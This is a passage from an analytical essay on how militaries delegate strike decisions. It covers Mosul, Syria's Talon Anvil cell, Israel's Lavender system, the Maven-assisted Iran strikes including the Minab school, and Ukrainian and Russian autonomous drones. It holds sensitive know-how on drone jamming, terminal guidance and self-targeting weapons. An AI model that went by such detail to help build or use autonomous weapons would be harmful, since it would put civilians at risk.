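The bomb hit at 0824. By later calculations it should have damaged no more than a fifth of the house, but the whole building collapsed, killing 101 civilians inside and four next door. Another 36 people may have died. Isler, the US Air Force general who led the inquiry, concluded that the bomb had set off explosives stored there by Islamic State, which had more than four times its explosive weight. He found that the approving officer had followed the law and the rules of engagement, and could not have predicted that civilians were there. A military casualty file published by Airwars (2022), a group that monitors civilian harm, records that the Iraqi military put the toll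 at 61, that civil defence workers reported at least 137 bodies, and that some sources gave figures as high as 520.

Isler was investigating his own coalition, and one detail in his account weakens his conclusion. Coalition surveillance had shown fighters driving families from their homes in the district. More than a hundred people then took shelter with a well-known neighbour, but surveillance missed them going in. Staff who knew about the evictions could still have asked where the families had gone, and might then have been more likely to suspect that civilians were inside the houses still standing.

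This strike is nevertheless a poor example of reckless delegation. Iraqi observers had watched the sector for three days and the cell in Erbil had its own intelligence, but neither knew about the families. Giving the decision to a more senior or more junior officer would not have helped unless someone had also had time to ask the residents. At most 84 minutes passed between the start of the assault and the explosion, and the strike was the sixth of 81 coalition engagements in support of the same force that day. Isler's summary does not show whether Townsend's directive had led officers to expect faster answers.

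### Self-defence strikes in Syria

One unit moved approval much further down the chain of command. Dave Philipps, Eric Schmitt and Mark Mazzetti reported in the New York Times in December 2021 that a secret strike cell called Talon Anvil, at times with fewer than 20 people, chose targets for the US special operations task force in Syria between 2014 and 2019. By 2017 commanders on the scene had formal authority to approve strikes, but a former senior official told the reporters that the decision often fell to the senior enlisted soldier on shift, usually a sergeant first class or a master sergeant.

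A planned strike required the cell to gather intelligence and watch the target, often for hours. A strike in self-defence could skip most of this, because troops under fire cannot wait. Self-defence included defending local allies as well as Americans, and it allowed strikes on anyone who showed "hostile intent". Former officials said the task force interpreted hostile intent so broadly that a car miles from the nearest friendly soldier could qualify. An Air Force officer who reviewed the task force's strikes told the newspaper that by late 2018 it was claiming self-defence for about 80 per cent of them, although its own soldiers were usually well behind the front.

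The cell was able to skip the checks because it could decide for itself which strikes counted as self-defence. No superior had given it a general right to do so. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who had seen the classified casualty data, told the reporters that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria was ten times that of similar operations he had tracked in Afghanistan. The 80 per cent figure depends on one officer's review, but Lewis's comparison also suggests that the ordinary checks were not working.

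In the best-known strike, on 18 March 2019, American aircraft bombed a crowd near the town of Baghuz, in Islamic State's last pocket of territory. The task force classed the strike as self-defence. Staff in Qatar, who were watching a sharper drone video than the task force had, saw women and children. Central Command later acknowledged that about 80 people had died, but said it could not tell how many were civilians. A Pentagon review in 2022 counted 52 fighters and four civilians among the dead, and found that the commander had broken no rules of engagement. It criticised how the military had reported and investigated the strike, but the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

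In December 2021, Azmat Khan reported in the New York Times on more than 1,300 of the military's assessments of alleged civilian casualties. She found faulty intelligence and hurried targeting, but no assessment that led to disciplinary action. Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for Central Command, replied that "mistakes do happen" even with the best technology and that the military tried to learn from them. Khan's evidence is harder to dismiss than anonymous testimony because it came from the military's own files, although these cover only the cases the military chose to assess.

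### Israel's order of 7 October 2023

Israel loosened its rules for air strikes within hours of the Hamas-led attack that killed about 1,200 people on 7 October 2023. The New York Times described the change in December 2024 in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. An order issued at 1 p.m. on the day of the attack gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike thousands of militants and military sites that had not been priorities in earlier wars in Gaza, according to a summary by Al-Quds (2024). It allowed them to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. Dawn reports that the military also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger in a day. The high command kept the decisions on a few strikes against senior Hamas leaders that each endangered more than 100 people.

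The order let lower-ranking officers approve more strikes and raised the number of civilian deaths they could risk. According to The Jerusalem Post, the military had previously attacked such militants only when they were alone outside, but officers could now attack them at home among family or other civilians. A government could make either change without the other. For example, delegating approval while keeping the old limit on civilian deaths would make strikes faster but no more permissive.

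A fixed limit also means that an officer no longer has to judge whether killing one junior militant is worth 20 lives, because his superiors have already decided. He only has to compare the estimated civilian deaths with the limit, so his decision depends heavily on the estimate. Nukta's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* repeats the newspaper's finding that officers often used a "crude statistical model", which relied partly on mobile phone activity in the neighbourhood. Suppose a building normally houses 40 people and three-quarters of the area's phones have gone. The model predicts ten people inside. But if families who stayed in the area have gathered there, as they did in Mosul, the true figure could be 60.

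The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said it still followed the law. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That count cannot show how many of those deaths the new order caused, because Israel was also dropping far more bombs than in earlier wars, in a crowded territory where Hamas fighters lived and worked among civilians.

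### Lavender

Software supplied some of the names. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on a system called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data, then scored other people in Gaza on how closely they matched. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. A manual check of several hundred names found it was right about 90 per cent of the time, and officers then received permission to use its lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

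One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man, because the armed groups had no women in those roles. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the error rate was 10 per cent across the list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants, and checking the target's sex would catch only the women among them.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The Guardian then reported on a lecture from early 2023 in which an Israeli intelligence officer described machine learning software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. He stressed that humans made the decisions. The lecture makes the denial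 about AI hard to accept, but it does not show how carefully anyone checked names during the war.

The database exists, and the military says the rules changed. Two separate investigations found that officers could attack junior militants at home if they risked killing no more than about 20 civilians. Only anonymous officers have reported the 37,000 names, the 20-second checks and the 10 per cent error rate. The error rate also depends on who counts as a militant, and some of those officers said that the definition changed during the war. There is no public figure for how many of the people marked were then attacked.

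### Maven and the first day of the war on Iran

The United States used software on a larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software, combines different kinds of intelligence and helps officers choose and assign targets. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Maven helped the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in a month. Admiral Brad Cooper, who headed Central Command, said in March that AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

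The US Army had prepared for this pace. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that one of its corps wanted to make 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour, including decisions not to strike. She also reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people divided 1,000 decisions among themselves, they would have an average of 72 seconds for each decision to finish in an hour.

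The Pentagon has not published how many people checked targets in Iran, so this calculation assumes that 20 officers each spent half of a 12-hour day checking targets, for a total of 120 hours a day. It also assumes that one commander spent 12 hours a day solely on final approval, and that every target got equal time.

| Strikes | Targets | Staff time for each | Commander's time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
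| Mosul, 17 March 2017 | 81 | 89 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Iran, daily average in the first month | 433 | 17 minutes | 100 seconds |
| Iran, first 24 hours, checked that day | 1,000 | 7 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Iran, first 24 hours, checked over the previous 60 days | 1,000 | 7.2 hours | 43 minutes |

The last row is probably closest to what happened on the first day, since planners can choose fixed sites such as naval bases long before a war. Starting early gives the staff plenty of time for each target, but some of the checks are up to two months old when the bombs fall. If the staff check every target again on the final day, they again have seven minutes for each. A military that wants to hit 1,000 targets in a day must therefore rely on old checks, brief checks or a much larger staff.

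### The school at Minab

One of that morning's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials say it killed at least 156 people, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Other reported tolls vary slightly, and *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by 95.5 WSB, found that no complete list of the dead was available.

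The school stood on the edge of a Revolutionary Guard compound. A week after the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that neither the United States nor Israel had claimed it, and that an Israeli military spokesperson knew of no Israeli strikes in the area. In June President Trump said he did not think the United States was responsible, because "there were missiles flying all over the place". The damage makes a stray missile unlikely, since Amnesty International found that guided weapons had hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the compound. Reuters reported that an initial US military investigation had found that American forces were probably responsible.

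Officials and investigators give different reasons for the attack:

- Sources told CNN that the military had meant to hit the neighbouring naval base and struck the school by accident because its intelligence was out of date, as Yeung (2026) reports in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*.
- Senior commanders disregarded warnings in a database that some of the intelligence on targets in Iran was years old, according to CNN's sources, whose account Anadolu Ajansı (2026) summarised in July.
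- A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without checking it properly. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission called this reckless and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. The US State Department did not consider the report credible.
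- Press reports citing US officials also blame over-reliance on AI, as O'Connor notes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

The first two explanations are compatible, and they suggest that the check was out of date more than that it was rushed. The UN mission's account differs because a report that a commander is at a site can go out of date within hours, so the school might have been added to the list late. If CNN's sources are right, senior officers had the warnings and went ahead, so giving the decision to a more senior officer would not have saved the school.

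The software's role in the strike is less clear. An old database entry could also mislead an officer working on paper, but a system that produces targets faster than staff can update the records behind them will put more old entries in front of commanders. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human made the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

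The Pentagon's inquiry could settle some of this. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members who had taken part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The inquiry then stayed with a military command for months while leaders delayed ordering a standard review of the intelligence, sources told CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Members of Congress called for the results on 13 July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In September the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, and by 26 November it had not published any results.

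### Approval and judgement

A human approved strikes in all three campaigns, at least on paper. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer's approval is a useful control only if he could have found a reason to refuse, which requires time and information other than the recommendation itself.

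An officer who approves strikes can keep his formal authority while losing the time and information he needs to judge them. More targets per day leave him less time for each. If software has already combined the intelligence into a single recommendation, he may see the recommendation without knowing when the photograph it relies on was taken. His superiors may also narrow his task, for example to confirming that a target is male or that the estimate of civilian deaths is below 20.

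The habit of trusting machines, which Patriot crews showed with their displays, makes this worse. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, cite research in which people accepted demonstrably wrong automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time. If 20 of 1,000 proposed targets were mistakes and officers behaved the same way, they would approve 12 to 16 of the mistakes. The rate in a real headquarters could be quite different, and nobody will know it unless someone checks past approvals.

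Lewis, who had studied the strikes in Syria, told O'Connor in relation to Iran that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Checking afterwards is a sound way to improve later decisions, but it does not help people whom earlier strikes hit by mistake. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time officers had to review targets was "exceedingly small", and that leaders had confused the number of strikes with progress towards victory. A commander who believes that speed wins wars will see a longer check mainly as a hindrance.

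Careful review can also lead to deaths. The Iraqi soldiers in Mosul would have stayed under sniper fire while the cell in Erbil asked more questions. This argument for faster approval is much weaker when the target is a fixed site on the first morning of a war the attacker chose to start.

### Whether commanders took authority back

After a Patriot missile shot down an American pilot in 2003, the US Air Force quickly took away Patriot crews' authority to fire. Civilian deaths in these air campaigns seldom led commanders to withdraw authority in the same way. Isler found that the Mosul strike had followed the rules, so the coalition had little reason to change them. The New York Times's account of Talon Anvil suggests that low-ranking soldiers kept approving strikes in Syria until 2019.

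The newspaper's reports in 2021 had more influence. The following year Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm, which added specialists to headquarters and set up a centre to study the problem. These controls gave the approving officer better advice without moving the decision to a higher rank. President Biden did take back some decisions in October 2022 by requiring his approval to target terrorism suspects outside war zones, but he exempted Iraq and Syria. But in 2025 the Pentagon under Pete Hegseth cut back the civilian-protection offices, and CBS News reported that he had given commanders more freedom to approve strikes outside conventional battlefields.

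Israel partly reversed its order within weeks. In November 2023, according to the New York Times, it halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger without special permission when they attacked low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat. Strikes on such militants that risked between 10 and 20 lives therefore needed higher approval again, though the rules remained much looser than before the war. After Israeli drones killed seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen in April 2024, the military dismissed two officers within days. Most of the victims were foreigners from allied countries, whose governments demanded an explanation.

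Commanders seem to take authority back when deaths damage their own side or its mission. General McChrystal restricted air strikes on Afghan houses in 2009 because he thought civilian deaths were turning the population against his forces. American leaders had less reason to expect such damage in Iran, where they were not trying to win over the people near the targets. O'Connor reports that by July Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, so slower approval would have hindered him little by then.

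## Drones in the Ukraine war, 2022–2026

In Ukraine, a drone pilot often loses contact with his drone seconds before it reaches the target because the enemy jams the radio link, whereas officers who approved air strikes on Iran could usually reach their pilots until the bomb fell. Ukraine has also run short of soldiers since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. It has responded by giving more freedom to small teams of soldiers and, more cautiously, to the software in their drones.

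### Small teams and a market for drones

Livingstone (2026) reports in *'We don't have infantry'* that Ukrainian front-line units often have only 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Drones fill many of the gaps. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year of one type alone, the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through its camera.

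Much of this change came from soldiers and manufacturers. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) found that they were adding autonomous functions without any written strategy, mainly in response to Russian actions and what the market offered. *Speed and Risk* (2026) describes a technician who noticed that the spool of a cable-guided drone had a hollow core and now packs electronics into it.

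Units can also choose some of their own equipment. Under a scheme that Ukraine expanded in 2025, drone units upload video of their strikes, and officials check it and award points. The units spend these points in an online shop called Brave1 Market. The government decides how many points each kind of target earns, and The Guardian reported in November 2025 that the government had raised the reward for killing a soldier from six points to twelve. This is an unusual form of control because it influences what units attack without forbidding anything. In terms of the earlier illustration, it reduces b, the gap between a subordinate's aims and his superior's, but it may also lead units to neglect work that earns no points.

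Some commanders have changed their tactics without waiting for new doctrine. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, describes an attack in about seven phases that several officers worked out for themselves. The attackers spend days finding the enemy's guns, drone pilots and supply routes, then cut off the enemy position and wear it down. Infantry go in near the end, and the commander can stop after any phase. Officers put losses at 5 to 10 per cent in successful attacks that used the method, and at up to 50 per cent in failed attacks that did not. The comparison favours the method, because it sets successes against failures and comes from two commanders who helped to develop it.

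Artillery crews have gained some latitude too. Guns now fight singly instead of in batteries, and a crew that sees a drone watching it holds fire unless ordered to shoot anyway. Jamming leaves less room for independence. A unit that switches on its jammers without warning its neighbours can bring down their drones and ruin their attack, so even platoons have to coordinate their jamming. This is the loss from poor coordination, labelled C in the illustration.

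Watling chose units that had been unusually successful, and other Ukrainian officers describe a more rigid army. In May 2025 Oleksandr Shyrshyn, a battalion commander in the 47th Mechanised Brigade, publicly asked to resign over what he considered senseless tasks from his generals. One officer's complaint doesn't show how common such orders are, but it is consistent with an army in which many senior commanders began their careers under the Soviet system. A Ukrainian captain's freedom to make decisions still seems to depend heavily on his brigade.

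### Russian infantry guided from above

Russia has spread out its infantry but given them little to decide. Watling describes groups of two to five soldiers who creep towards Ukrainian positions behind sheets that hide their body heat. Each soldier wears a radio round his neck, and a command post watching through a drone's camera tells the group where to go until it reaches its hiding place.

Dispersion usually favours delegation, but here the drone shows the commander what each group is facing, so V, the loss from deciding on old information, is small. The soldiers have little training, so b is large. Both conditions favour control from above, much as radio did in the German divisions of the Second World War. Watling thinks the method is increasingly effective at killing Ukrainians but wasteful, because Russian soldiers die before they gain the experience that would let their commanders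 trust them. 19FortyFive also blames Russia's rigid command and lack of strong non-commissioned officers, and describes the gains as marginal and won with heavy losses.

For years Russia wanted a single automated command system for all its forces. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026) finds that Russia no longer prioritizes this and is gradually moving towards software that troops need at the front.

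### Rubikon and the return of central planning

Ukraine's loose network of drone teams worked best while Russia had nothing similar. The researcher Bob Tollast writes in RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine's drone warriors* (2025) that small, semi-autonomous units were very good at causing chaos at that stage. Russia then studied Ukrainian methods and built Rubikon, a highly organised unit that hunts Ukrainian drone crews. Tollast thinks Ukraine now needs a clear, centralised battle plan of its own.

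Drone crews are easier to hunt than their small size suggests. A reconnaissance team's equipment can weigh 1.5 tonnes, its radios reveal its position, and FPV pilots have to stay still while they fly. Watling reports that Russian attacks have pushed crews back from the front, so their drones can't reach as far beyond it. A team can hide well and move often, but it can't provide its own air defence, so a higher-level commander has to decide which teams to protect.

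Ukraine has already centralised its long-range attacks. On 10 July 2026 President Zelensky signed a decree creating a single Long-Range Strike Command. The command brings together drone formations, missile forces, naval drones and intelligence support from several agencies (Ryan, *Ukraine's Long-Range Strike Command*). Central control suits a fixed target such as a refinery for the same reasons it suited Sharon's attack on Umm-Qatef in 1967.

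### How the link breaks

An FPV drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals by broadcasting a stronger one on the same frequencies. According to CSIS, Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to disrupt wide areas. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with its drones.

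The radio link can fail even without enemy interference. Hills and buildings block the signal, so a pilot may lose the picture as his drone dives. A working link can still lag by two or three seconds. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering at a place it has already left.

Portable jammers cut the pilot's control of a drone only for a short distance near the target. A drone flying at 25 metres a second crosses the last 250 metres in ten seconds. By then the pilot has already found the target and decided to attack it, but he can no longer steer.

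### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance does the steering for him. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment and a former pilot, explained the process to Business Insider in an interview summarised in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). Together with the systems that CSIS examined, his account gives these steps:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the enemy and looks for a target on the video. One widely used system, the VGI-9, will not guide an attack unless he has entered a PIN code before the mission, so an enemy who captures the drone cannot use that function.
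2. He marks the target on his screen.
3. Software on the drone follows the marked object in the camera's picture and keeps correcting the flight path towards it.
4. If the video or the control signal disappears, the drone carries on and completes the attack.

A kit called ZIR consists of a camera and a computer about the size of a bar of soap. It can lock on to a target from a kilometre away, well outside a portable jammer's reach, and fly the drone by itself for up to three kilometres.

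The pilot chooses the target and delegates the steering, but if the link fails after the drone locks on, he cannot call off the attack. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away and flies at 25 metres a second takes 40 seconds to hit, and a civilian car could pull up beside the target in that time.

### Hit rates, cost and numbers

CSIS reported in 2025 that this kind of guidance raised the share of successful attacks from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. A unit needs nearly seven drones on average per hit at a 15 per cent success rate, and between one and two at 75 per cent. At those rates, a guided drone is cheaper per hit if it costs less than five times as much as an unguided one. War Room (2025) notes that volunteer groups such as Victory Drones are trying to lower the price of the guidance.

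Ukrainian pilots have been less enthusiastic. One experienced commander told Watling that his pilots would never use "pixel lock", a common form of terminal guidance, if they could keep the video feed. He said it caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness" against most targets. Operators generally thought it helped mainly against objects with a regular outline, such as air defence systems, antennas and other drones.

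The two reports partly measure different things. The CSIS study relied on interviews with officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, and its figures include any hit within a "reasonable radius". A skilled pilot aims for the weak spot on a tank and may count anything else as a failure. The comparison also depends on how often the link breaks. If, for example, a pilot with working video hits 40 per cent of the time and a drone that locks on early hits 25 per cent, the software does better only when jamming cuts the video on more than 37.5 per cent of flights. If jamming cuts the video on half of flights, manual control hits 20 per cent of the time. A pilot who steers for as long as he can and then leaves the rest to the software hits 32.5 per cent of the time, provided he has marked the target before the video fails. Many pilots could therefore dislike the software and still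 want it on their drones.

Few drones had such software at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. In August 2026 Zhluktenko said a considerable share of modern Ukrainian drones could lock on to a target, but he gave no figure.

### A cable instead of software

Another way to avoid jamming is to replace the radio link with a thin glass cable, which a fibre-optic drone unrolls behind it as it flies. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so the pilot can see the target until impact and turn the drone away at the last second. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), such drones made up 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth.

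The prediction in the earlier illustration was that a commander who gets a telephone line to the front should take decisions back, and the cable lets a drone pilot do much the same. Van Creveld's two options also apply here, since the cable carries more information and terminal guidance lets the drone operate with less. The National Guard was under as much pressure from jamming as anyone, and for most of its drones it chose the cable, which kept a human in control throughout.

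This is strong evidence that a broken link need not lead to autonomous weapons, though the figure covers only one force and a fibre-optic drone can also carry targeting software. The cable causes problems too, as the table shows.

| Response to jamming | Who chooses the target | Who steers at the end | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Pilot | Pilot | The drone can fly only as far as its cable, which can snag or break |
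| Terminal guidance | Pilot | Software | The pilot may be unable to stop the attack |
| Self-targeting drone | Software, within limits set before launch | Software | Nobody checks the target |
| Artillery | Gun crew or its commander | Nobody, for ordinary shells | Unguided shells cannot follow a moving target |

The table includes artillery because Ukrainian units rely on it when heavy jamming makes drones inefficient. Laser-guided shells are immune to jamming, according to Watling, but a person or machine has to keep a laser on the target.

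Cable-guided drones don't ease the shortage of soldiers, because each one still needs a pilot, and Russian troops can still find and strike those pilots. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics said in the 24 Канал report that autonomous functions matter partly because they let one operator control several drones at once. If he is right, the shortage of soldiers will push Ukraine towards autonomy even where jamming no longer does.

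An army can replace soldiers with machines without letting the machines make decisions. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. People operated all of the robots by remote control, according to CSIS.

### Drones that choose their own targets

A few drones in this war have selected targets themselves. The earliest known case is Ukrainian, and it has not been independently confirmed. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, told New Scientist that in 2024 ten of his quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in what he called "Terminator Mode", with no video feed or link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of the drone. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* recounts that people then flew other drones over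 the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that his company has not repeated the trial.

If the account is accurate, the only control during the attack was the choice of area. That might be enough on a stretch of front where the only people are enemy soldiers. It would not protect a wounded man, a prisoner or a lost Ukrainian scout.

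Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself, using a small Nvidia computer. The agency based this on captured wreckage, which can show what a drone was able to do but not how often it did so. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Russia had tested self-targeting drones without any reported deaths until the summer of 2026.

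The best-documented case came on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its evidence:

- The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.
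- The Molniyas had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could have steered them.
- Each carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- Ukrainian experts could read the data on the computer, which was not encrypted. They found images of the terrain, which help a drone stay on course, and code for recognising particular kinds of target.

The code is the most important evidence because a drone without an antenna might be flying to a fixed point, as older missiles do, but such a drone would not need software that recognises propane tanks. The analysis comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who have a stake in the story. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the hardware was, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

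Software made only part of the targeting decision in Zaporizhzhia. A human operator had chosen the petrol station, and the drone was meant to choose a propane tank there, but it failed to fly round a nearby building and never reached one. The deaths resulted more from the operator's choice of a petrol station and the drone's poor navigation than from the software misidentifying a target. A drone that searched a whole city for targets would have far more freedom to choose.

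Reports disagree about whether Russia is still experimenting with such drones. Ukrainian officials say it has been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the fatal attack, Костенко's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (2026) reported a claim by the Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash that Russia was already using them there in large numbers. Investigators have since found the same Nvidia computer in a new Russian cruise missile, and Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reported in November that several types of Russian weapon carry it. The computer alone proves little, since a missile can use one to navigate without GPS.

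Ukraine is also testing self-targeting systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July. No deaths have been reported from those tests. Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses a drone called Bumblebee that can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) concluded in September that such weapons did not yet dominate the battlefield, but she thought hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be in action within a few years.

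### Ukraine's rules and the argument about approval

Ukraine's position on human approval is unclear. UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian government backs, reports that the defence ministry's rules ban fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. It also reports, in the same article, that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. Both could be true if the rules are internal instructions. But the tests in Crimea would seem to break such a ban unless it exempts trials. In 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian law did not define an autonomous weapon, and that many people used "autonomous" for any drone without a crew.

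A pilot who loses his video ten seconds before impact can no longer check the target, so terminal guidance can count as human control only if he approves the strike when he marks the target. The drone then acts on a decision that is up to a minute or two old. This delay matters little if the target is a dug-in gun, but it matters more if the target is a vehicle driving into a village.

Some critics think human approval means little. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators nearly always feel pressure to defer to the machine. The air campaigns in Gaza and Iran suggest that his objection is strong for software that proposes targets, but it is weaker for target lock, where the pilot finds the target before the software does anything. Hoskins does not want Ukraine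 to hold back. He expects any country fighting for its existence to use whatever it has, and to come into conflict with international law as a result.

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the same outlet that states needed clearer rules. Governments are still negotiating at the United Nations, and no binding treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Ukrainian manufacturers doubt that anyone could enforce a halt. Maksym Savanevskyi speaks for The Fourth Law, a company that sells terminal guidance modules. LB.ua published an interview with him under a headline saying that stopping the technology is already impossible.

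Kokhanovskyy, whose drones flew the 2024 test, is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the battery needs humans only at the last step, "for now." One person taking 15 seconds per target, the pace assumed earlier for air defence, would need 16 minutes to approve all 64 attacks. A commander facing a mass raid would have to find more people, let each person approve several attacks at once, or drop human approval.

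## Whether an AI system can be commanded like a subordinate

A commander who drops human approval for a battery of 64 interceptors gives software a decision that an officer used to make. Many soldiers and scholars treat this as one more case of military delegation, and the history of delegation then seems to predict how far it will go. The argument has three steps:

1. Delay, broken communications and shortages of soldiers have pushed commanders to let subordinates decide without supervision.
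2. AI systems now operate under the same pressures.
3. Commanders will therefore let AI systems decide without supervision.

The first step is only sometimes true, since Ludendorff and Hitler both took back control of decisions when they were in trouble. The third step also needs a premise that the argument leaves out. Commanders who delegated had reasons to trust people they could not watch. A Prussian general who had lost touch with a captain knew that the captain had studied the same cases, understood the purpose of the order and would answer for what he did. If an AI system offers neither these reasons nor a substitute, commanders may refuse to delegate to it, or may delegate anyway and regret it.

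### Shared training and intent

Mission command requires everyone from squad leaders to senior officers to "share a common ethos and tactical frameworks", according to *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*. Prussia spent decades schooling its officers to that standard and had to start over with each new class of cadets, whereas engineers can train software once and copy it to ten thousand drones.

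Deciding what the software should learn is harder. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine a soldier telling a swarm of drones the objective, its wider purpose and any limits. The software then returns the probability that it can carry out the mission. They think this could work if the soldier and the algorithm shared enough reference points. Officers get theirs from war games, map exercises and visits to old battlefields, so Jensen and Kwon want the Army to record the decisions made in such exercises as data. That is a plausible substitute for a staff college, but a record of what an officer chose may not show why he chose it, and a subordinate needs to know the reason when the situation changes.

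In 2020 the security analyst Robert Bunker rated how well machines could meet the US Army's principles of mission command. He judged that they could meet the principle of competence. The table gives his other ratings, with reasons from *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026).

| Principle | Can a machine meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine cannot return it |
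| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Researchers disagree about whether it can extend from technical matters to moral ones |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Intent can set bounds on a machine's actions, but confusion in battle blurs them |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Simple tasks translate well, while broad missions imply actions that nobody has spelled out |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | In complex surroundings a machine is more likely to misread its limits |
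| Risk acceptance | Yes | A machine can calculate a risk and act on the result |

Software can estimate that a strike will kill ten civilians, but someone still has to decide whether the target is worth ten lives. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay distinguish prediction, which they say AI makes cheap, from judgement, which means deciding what different outcomes are worth. In their view, AI works best where data are plentiful and people agree on what they want, as in much of logistics, and worst where data are scarce and people disagree about goals, as in many command decisions. They conclude that AI makes humans more important in war.

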